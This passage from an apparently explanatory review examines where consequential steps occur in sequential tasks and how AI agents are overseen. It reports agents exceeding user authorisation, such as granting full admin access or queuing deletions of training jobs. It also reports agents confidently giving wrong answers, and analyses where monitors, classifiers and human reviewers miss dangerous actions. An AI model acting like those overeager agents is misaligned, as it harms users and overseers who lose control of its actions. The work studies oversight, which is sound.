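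The study covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital. About 9.6% of them died. For each four-hour step, the data include 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

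Fatemi and colleagues trained two networks on these records. The first receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. With the sign reversed, its ideal value for a treatment is the lowest achievable chance of death once the patient has received it:

$$p_{\text{death}} = p_{\text{dead-end}} + p_{\text{immediate}} + p_{\text{later}}$$

Here $p_{\text{dead-end}}$ is the chance that the treatment leads straight to a dead-end, $p_{\text{immediate}}$ the chance that the patient dies immediately, and $p_{\text{later}}$ the chance that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. The second network receives +1 for each recovery and estimates the highest achievable chance of survival. The second network would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but both networks make errors, so the method raises a flag only when they agree.

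By definition, a patient is in a dead-end only if even the best treatment fails. But estimates for rarely used treatments are unreliable, so Fatemi and colleagues judged each state by the median estimate across its 25 treatments. They raised a red flag when the median chance of death was above 25% according to the first network and the median chance of recovery was below 75% according to the second. A red flag therefore means that about half of the treatments or more look dangerous, a much weaker claim than that none can help. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as exact dead-ends.

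The table shows the share of test patients whose condition raised a red flag at different times:

| Hours before the end of the record | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died still had no red flag. With the same thresholds, the method flagged 12.2% of the treatments doctors gave to dying patients 24 hours before the end, and 0.6% of those given to survivors.

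The false-positive rates are low partly because Fatemi and colleagues measured them on the last day of each patient's record. A survivor's record typically ends with discharge from intensive care, so most survivors were presumably recovering by then. A doctor would care more about how often a flag is right when it first appears. Among test patients with at least 24 hours of data before their first flag and 16 hours after it, 74 died and 77 survived, a death rate about five times that of the average patient. These first flags include yellow ones, which have looser thresholds.

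Flags that persisted were more informative. Only 0.5% of survivors had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with about a third of the patients who died. But a doctor who waited eight hours to see whether a flag persisted would lose two steps in which a different treatment might have helped.

A flag may also come after staff have noticed the problem. In one patient's record, the estimated chance of survival fell sharply between steps 5 and 6. Staff had put the patient on a ventilator at step 4, and at step 6 nurses reported low blood pressure and a possible move to comfort care. For patients who died, the record can end when staff disconnect life support or when the patient asks to stop treatment, so some apparent dead-ends may reflect a decision to stop treatment.

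*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) aimed to give alerts earlier. Its networks estimate the range of possible outcomes for each treatment, and the method judges the treatment by the average of the worst ones, such as the worst tenth. On newer records from 6,188 patients, divided into one-hour steps, it gave alerts about ten hours earlier on average than the original method.

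The new method also better separated patients who died from those who survived. Given one random patient from each group, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the original method and 50% for chance. Adding only a penalty against optimistic guesses about rarely tried treatments raised the original method's figure to 77%, so most of the improvement didn't require estimating the whole range of outcomes. The new method flagged survivors earlier too, so a hospital that wants more notice would have to accept more false alarms or adjust the thresholds.

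### Moments when doctors choose differently

Another way to find important moments is to look for disagreement between doctors. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with time divided into one-hour steps. It calls a state a decision point if at least two of four treatment options (fluids, vasopressors, both or neither) were each chosen in at least 20 very similar cases.

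The decision points were grouped into 33 clusters, few enough for intensive-care doctors to check the recommended treatment for each. The largest cluster alone contained 117,730 decision points, about a fifth of the 555,196 steps in the training data. The method greatly reduces the number of rules an expert has to read, but a doctor following those rules would still meet decision points often.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of a decision's importance. Doctors may disagree because both treatments work equally well, in which case the action gap is close to zero. If they all make the same mistake, the method finds no decision point, much as the value drop misses an error that an agent always makes.

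### Outcomes that the records do not contain

*Clinical decision making under uncertainty* points out that hospital records show what happened after the treatment a doctor chose, not what would have happened with the alternatives. This is a serious problem when doctors choose treatments partly for reasons missing from the records.

Suppose some patients look identical in the records, but half are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Without treatment, 10% of the mildly ill and 50% of the severely ill would die. A drug halves the risk of death for everyone. Doctors can tell the groups apart at the bedside, and they give the drug to 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones. As a result, 23% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated patients. A program that learned from these records would flag the drug as dangerous, even though it saves lives.

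The same thing could have happened in the sepsis study. Doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors around the time that the estimated values fell. The treatments may have harmed the patients, or the doctors may have been responding to a decline already under way. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, uses a similar penalty against optimistic guesses, warns that the penalty cannot remove this kind of bias, and presents its recommendations as hypotheses to test.

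Researchers are now testing one such hypothesis, about when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when a patient needs a high dose of the first one, norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a reinforcement-learning study called OVISS, whose results favoured adding vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors in practice waited until 0.37.

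OVISS also predicted fewer deaths, but *ABC'S of AI* notes that the predicted benefit was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In randomised trials, patients given vasopressin-type drugs died 0.95 times as often as others (interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may make no difference to survival. Those trials mostly tested whether the drugs work, while OVISS studied when to start them. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a direct test in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, the scale needed to measure the consequence of one decision. The hospitals alternate in random order between a low starting threshold (0.1) and a high one (0.4), and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days.

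Long time steps can also hide a critical moment. Fatemi and colleagues cite evidence that several sepsis treatments save lives if doctors start them within 10 to 180 minutes of suspecting the disease. That whole window fits within one four-hour step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps.

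Sun and Tang trained models with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on data from the same patients. Under one training method, steps of one or two hours gave the best overall results, but the pattern changed under another. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to test models trained on a fixed schedule on irregular schedules. The models adapted poorly, and the usual checks on past records could not detect the problem because researchers had cut those records into the same fixed steps.

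### Which mammograms need a second reader

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

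*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the later results, which were clearer. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This suggests the extra detections were useful, since treatment tends to work better at that stage.

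The software sent only about 12% of the mammograms to a second reader, if we ignore extra readings to settle disagreements. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% reduction leaves 1,120, of which 120 are second readings. Radiologists needed about 175 readings to find each cancer with AI and 400 without it. But every mammogram still had at least one reader, so this rule can never save more than half of the readings.

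The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the readers differently. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. A programme that used only the risk scores might save as much work but find fewer additional cancers.

Finding more cancers at screening is most useful if fewer appear later. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The share of all cancers caught at screening was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, a statistically significant difference. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

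Interval cancers also show the limits of the risk scores. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. The cancers found at screening were probably easier to see. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader.

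A second reader could not have found every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing that cancer had followed, they saw no abnormality in 82 of the women (68.9%).

Programmes can also use AI to add a check instead of removing one. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading, but it still required both initial readings.

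Screening suits triage unusually well. The software scores a finished image, which the radiologist can read later without harm, and a mistake about one woman doesn't change the next woman's mammogram. An agent's early mistake, by contrast, can change every later step, and a harmful action may take effect before anyone reads the alert.

### Harmful advice from language models

Doctors and patients now also ask language models for medical advice, and an answer can cause harm by what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested this with 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changed details. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 in all. Leaving out an appropriate action was an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one was an error of commission. An error counted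 as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Even the worst system did better than no advice, which would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

A reviewer can at least see an error of commission. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, suggested cautiously trying again with extra medication and monitoring. A specialist reading this recommendation could have objected. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist.

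Reviewers who check only the actions a model proposes can miss what it left out. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. If the model leaves out that advice, the rest of the answer is still correct, and a reviewer would need to know what a complete answer contains to notice the gap. A language model's log has no entry for a test that the model didn't consider ordering. The sepsis studies partly avoid this problem because giving neither fluids nor vasopressors is one of the 25 treatments, so withholding them appears in the data as a decision.

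Omissions also complicate any count of critical steps. If an agent should have ordered a test but didn't, the omission has no single location, because the agent could have ordered the test at many points. There may be a last moment when the test would still have helped, but a study that labels only the actions in a log would miss it.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often omissions would hurt patients. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also describe their harm rates as scores on a selected set of cases, not as rates of actual injury.

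*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to look for omissions, found the same imbalance. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while average commission harm was 0.61 or less. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but the grader was an Opus model and may have favoured it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which model graders' agreement on absolute scores was 0.042, barely above chance. It also cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

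Having a doctor in charge reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians each write plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The physicians did better when they could use AI, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. When they used the assistant, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the assistant's. Some of what they left out may have seemed too obvious to write down, but the result suggests that a human reviewer can also introduce omissions.

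An agent can also leave out a check. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by searching a database of hospital records. Each question had two versions, one answerable from the records and one not. One question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above a certain level. An agent reported a dose given at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it, so the correct answer was that there was no such dose.

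Across seven models, the average success rate was 62.2% on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.4 failed without any tool error on 42.4% of the unanswerable questions, so a monitor that watched for error messages would have missed those failures. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but it had found evidence to justify declining in only about a third of those cases.

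These figures measure wrong answers, and a wrong insulin time in a research query may harm nobody. But they show that an agent can retrieve the right records, run every command successfully and still miss the one comparison that determines the answer. Running the agent again would expose some of these errors, since GPT-5.4 answered 82.4% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts but only 44.5% correctly every time. It would not expose an error that the agent repeats in all four attempts.

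## Whether consequential moments can be recognised in time

A supervisor can prevent a harmful step only by recognising it before the agent takes it. Automated checks do this fairly well when the action itself is visibly dangerous, such as a command that deletes a database. They do much worse when the agent acts on a false assumption and the resulting step looks routine. Human reviewers are not a reliable substitute, since they caught about one dangerous command in seven in a 2026 experiment.

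### Robots that ask for help

If a person decides when to step in, they have to watch the robot the whole time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot made that decision instead. It had learned by copying a person's demonstrations, and it handed over control when its situation was unfamiliar or when it seemed likely to fail.

To detect unfamiliar situations, they trained several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the demonstrations. If the copies proposed very different movements, the demonstrations offered little guidance there. To detect likely failure, they trained a network to estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, the chance of reaching the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, with later successes counting for slightly less. The risk is then

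$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The robot needs the risk estimate because some familiar situations, such as moving an eating utensil close to someone's mouth, leave little room for error. Measuring how far the robot's movement differs from a person's would not be enough, because a small difference can ruin a grasp, while a large one may be harmless when the arm is moving through empty space.

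The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help, and the method sets its thresholds to match. Hoque and colleagues chose a rate of 1% of time steps, so that figure doesn't measure how many steps matter.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could ask for help. It asked 1.35 times per attempt on average, and the person made about a fifth of the movements. Another robot, whose supervisor watched throughout and chose when to step in, also succeeded in all 20 attempts, with slightly less help. Letting the robot ask didn't produce better results than constant supervision, but the supervisor no longer had to watch. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

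Helping a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs took much less human effort. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and 15 of 15 with help, and the person made only about 2% of the movements.

To measure the human time saved, Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots for 350 time steps. The participants played a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. They define the burden on the supervisor as

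$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of times control passes to the person, $L$ is the time lost in switching, and $I$ is the number of actions the person takes each time. The robots asked for help 7.9 times per session on average, which is fewer than 1% of their steps. But each intervention lasted about 23 steps, so the person spent roughly half of the session controlling a robot.

The other half was still a real saving. When the same people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, they could not play the card game and completed 5.1 tasks instead of 9.2. With an older method of asking for help, they again completed 5.1 tasks, and they found 21 pairs of cards instead of 33.

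More recent detectors also catch most robot failures while the robot is still working. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of movement is uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Using either sign alone raised alarms sooner but stopped more runs that would have succeeded.

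Robots may be easier to monitor than coding agents because their failures often develop gradually and visibly. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a long manipulation failure as a slow spiral. A ring wedged against a cylinder is visible on camera, but a coding agent working in the wrong folder may run every command without an error.

Recognising trouble helps only if the intervention works. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI model as a robot's supervisor. In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without supervision. The supervisor intervened in 46 of them, but the corrective grasp, retry or handover that followed failed. The supervisor also intervened in all 11 scenes that the robot had solved alone but failed under supervision. In one false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

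In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on how useful past interventions had been, so that it asks for help when help is likely to be useful. This reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

### Finding the error after the run has ended

Models often choose the wrong step when locating an error, especially an early one, even when they have the complete log and know that the run failed. Locating an error during the run should be harder, because the model has neither advantage.

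*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected 102 failed coding runs averaging 52 steps. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each run, and their agreement was 0.78 before they discussed their differences. They then corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue. All 30 succeeded. This is better support than most such labels have, but a fair comparison would also need re-runs without the correction.

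The TrajAudit tool hides most of the output from the agent's commands but keeps the code changes and any messages containing words such as "error". A model first uses the test that the agent's code failed to guess where the problem lies. It then reads the shortened log and reopens hidden output when it needs more detail.

TrajAudit found the exact step in 52.0% of runs and came within three steps in 65.7%. A model that read the whole log at once found the exact step in 24.5%. TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3% without its first guess, which depends on the final test. A live monitor couldn't make that guess because the final test wouldn't have run yet.

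Depending on the underlying model, TrajAudit found 19% to 26% of errors that fell in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those near the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an early error leaves no visible change from correct to incorrect work, because everything afterwards builds on the same mistake. Of TrajAudit's wrong answers, 81% came after the marked step, by an average of 14.5 steps, which is more than a quarter of a typical run.

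A delay that long would make a live warning useless in many failures. In Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs, the median window for recovery was one step, and a monitor that read partial runs usually gave no advance warning.

Other methods show how much accuracy depends on which runs are used. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps depend on earlier ones, to separate the source of an error from the steps that repeat it. *DeFA* (2026) also traces these dependencies, and both use the Who&When runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six general-purpose models as judges.

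| Source | Runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled teams (at most 10 steps) | up to 46.0% |
| Rafi and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | up to 29.1% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When, 11 to 32 steps | 45.8% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When, 33 to 130 steps | 17.2% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | Short scientific tasks | 63.2% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | Long software tasks | up to 26.8% |

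Knowing roughly where the consequential step is may be good enough for someone debugging an agent. Rafi and colleagues located it to within five steps in up to 53.4% of the hand-built runs, but that window covers 11 steps, about a fifth of an average run in that set.

TrajAudit was right in 55.0% of long runs (those with at least 71 steps), slightly above its overall rate, perhaps because it hides so much irrelevant output. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports finding the exact step 90.86% of the time, far more often than the other methods did. But these methods all examine runs that have already failed, so their scores don't show how well they would warn of a failure during a run.

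A supervisor who doesn't know how a run will end also has to decide whether it contains an error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 runs, nearly half of them successful, by asking 20 models to label each step as helpful, neutral or wrong. The best model agreed with human annotators on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs.

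Most of these runs were short, with averages between 3 and 16 steps, and longer ones would probably be harder. The models also tended to label steps as helpful when they weren't. A monitor with this bias would raise few false alarms but miss many mistakes.

A step that matches a human label may still not be the one where the run went wrong. Shen and colleagues restarted agents from around the steps that AI judges had labelled, and found that the chance of success had not fallen at two-thirds of those steps.

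### Scoring a step from the model's own probabilities

A live warning can't wait for the hundreds of restarts that a value curve needs. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a score that needs none. They compare how likely a model is to take an action after reinforcement learning with how likely it was before:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

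Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Oh and colleagues prove that this ratio equals the action's advantage if training has found the best policy for its objective, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. A negative score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests that the action usually led to worse results.

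Suppose the model in the README run had a 50% chance of opening last year's configuration file before training and a 10% chance afterwards. The score for opening it is $\beta \log 0.2$, or about $-1.6\beta$, so a monitor could flag the step immediately. But if training had left the probability at 50%, the score would be zero, and the monitor would miss the step that decides the run. The proof doesn't cover this case, because a model that still chooses at random between a good file and a bad one is not the best possible policy.

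In their experiments, the score was better than models trained specifically to judge steps at predicting whether a run would succeed. It also located errors almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose. Anyone using the score needs the probabilities from both versions of the model, and companies rarely publish these for their most capable systems.

### The approval check in Claude Code

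Harmful actions can be easier to recognise than mistaken assumptions because the danger is often visible in the command. Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically checks tool calls, relies on this.

Anthropic designed the check to skip most calls. Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, go ahead immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, since a developer can review and reverse them. A second AI model, the classifier, examines the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

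The classifier first decides quickly whether to block a tool call, with instructions to block when in doubt. Calls it allows go ahead at once. If it would block a call, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

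| | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The quick answer alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. With both stages, the classifier would catch about eight and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one block in six would be correct instead of one in a hundred.

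The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the result is consistent with a rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Working out what the user had meant to allow was harder than recognising a destructive command. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

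The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Adding those made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's account of its work influenced the classifier's decisions. Without them, however, the classifier can't determine, for example, whether an agent asked to cancel a job looked up the job's name or guessed it.

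False alarms cause fairly little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more misses in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Auto mode has stopped some serious actions inside Anthropic. In one case, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 running containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In both cases, the danger could be recognised from the command and the request.

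A high number of blocks is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as a sign that the check is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include a false alarm. The figure doesn't show how many of Gusto's blocks prevented harm.

Auto mode also does little about the errors that decide whether a task succeeds. In the README run, the classifier would check the download at step 7 and the publication at step 10. It would not check step 4, where the agent opens last year's configuration file, because reading a file can't change anything. Most of the largest drops that Shen and colleagues measured also came at reads, which a check designed to prevent damage isn't meant to stop.

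### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied how well people find rare things by having them search pictures for a target, much as airport screeners look for weapons. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

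Most of this change comes from how people decide. They can still tell a target from a harmless object, but they want more evidence before saying they have found one. They may also stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

Feedback can make the effect stronger. According to Caruso and colleagues, people become increasingly reluctant to report a target when they learn after every picture that they were right to report nothing. A developer who approves a hundred commands without trouble gets much the same feedback.

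Training and experience do not remove the problem, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, such as making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Studies have found conflicting results on whether adding a second searcher helps.

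Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 pictures that more often contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250. Later experiments suggested that this worked by making targets seem more common, and that planted targets help mainly when they resemble the real ones.

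Airports already use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A company could plant fake dangerous commands among an agent's approval requests. It would need to know what real dangerous commands look like, and reviewers would have more requests to read. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of this method increased false alarms.

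These experiments are only a rough guide to agent oversight. Almost anyone can recognise a T at a glance, but a reviewer has to work out what a command would do. Dangerous commands may also be far rarer than the targets in most experiments, where a low rate is typically 10%.

### Testing reviewers against the automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

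The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the human testers' judgments with the classifier's would have helped very little. The classifier alone blocked 937 commands, and also stopping every command that a tester rejected would have raised the total to 943, because the testers rejected only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

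Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The classifier's rate stayed level, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. In either case, shorter sessions would not solve the problem, because testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start.

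Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier and published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. The gap is large enough that small choices in the study's design are unlikely to explain all of it, but an independent replication would be valuable.

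The artificial setting probably made people look worse, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Someone working on a company's live database might read more carefully. The choice of commands also matters, because the classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block and would easily catch commands that closely match them.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This made the task realistic in one respect, since such commands should be rare in ordinary work, but it means the study can't show whether people become more careful after a first alarm. The study also compares only the share of dangerous commands caught, and a reviewer who rejected every request would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also need the testers' false-positive rate.

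Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve an individual action. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would reject the same share if 3% of the actions were dangerous. But many users seem to want fewer requests, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval. In those sessions, the alternative to the classifier is no review.

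Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People may pay more attention to a plan because it arrives less often and describes the whole approach. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different solution, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they spot danger better in plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each, and harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

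This comparison is observational. Users choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have had more at stake. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 200 auto-mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about 6 seriously harmful flagged sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 12 per 100,000 in auto mode.

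## What concentration implies for the cost of human oversight

Few companies could afford to have a person read every step their agents take. Many have avoided the problem by keeping runs short. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer runs need selective review, and the argument for it has four premises:

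1. Few steps are consequential.
2. Someone or something can recognise those steps before they take effect.
3. A reviewer who sees one judges it well.
4. The pattern holds after reviewers stop watching everything else.

Few steps seem able to do lasting harm, since about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible. Steps that decide whether a task succeeds are less concentrated. A single step accounted for at least half of the loss in only 17 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues measured. Automated checks can detect visibly dangerous commands in time, but they rarely catch a routine-looking step that rests on a false assumption.

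Reviewers often misjudge what they see. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. There is also very little evidence on whether consequential decisions would stay concentrated under selective review, because most of the data come from agents that had no reason to avoid attention.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that a step is harmful, $h$ the harm it would do, and $s$ the chance that the reviewer stops it. If $c$ is the cost of the reviewer's time and $d$ the cost of the delay, a review is worthwhile when

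$$p \times h \times s > c + d$$

Suppose a review costs $1, the delay costs nothing, and a wrong deletion would cost $10,000. Review then pays if the chance of harm is above 0.02% with a reviewer who stops half of all harmful deletions, or above 0.07% with one who stops 13.6%. If a developer also has to wait, at a cost of $4, both thresholds rise fivefold. This calculation omits the added cost of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

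DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a simpler version for a person who is always right. An agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being correct falls below

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

where $c_\ell$ is the cost of asking and $c_w$ the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. They also prove that an agent that consistently overestimates or underestimates its accuracy raises the expected cost.

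In one study, eight language models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model was told how accurate a simple forecasting method was for the case, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or ask a human. GPT-5-mini was as likely to ask as to act when the accuracy was 53%, while for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that figure was 91%. A company that swapped one model for the other could see its reviewers' workload change sharply without changing any policy.

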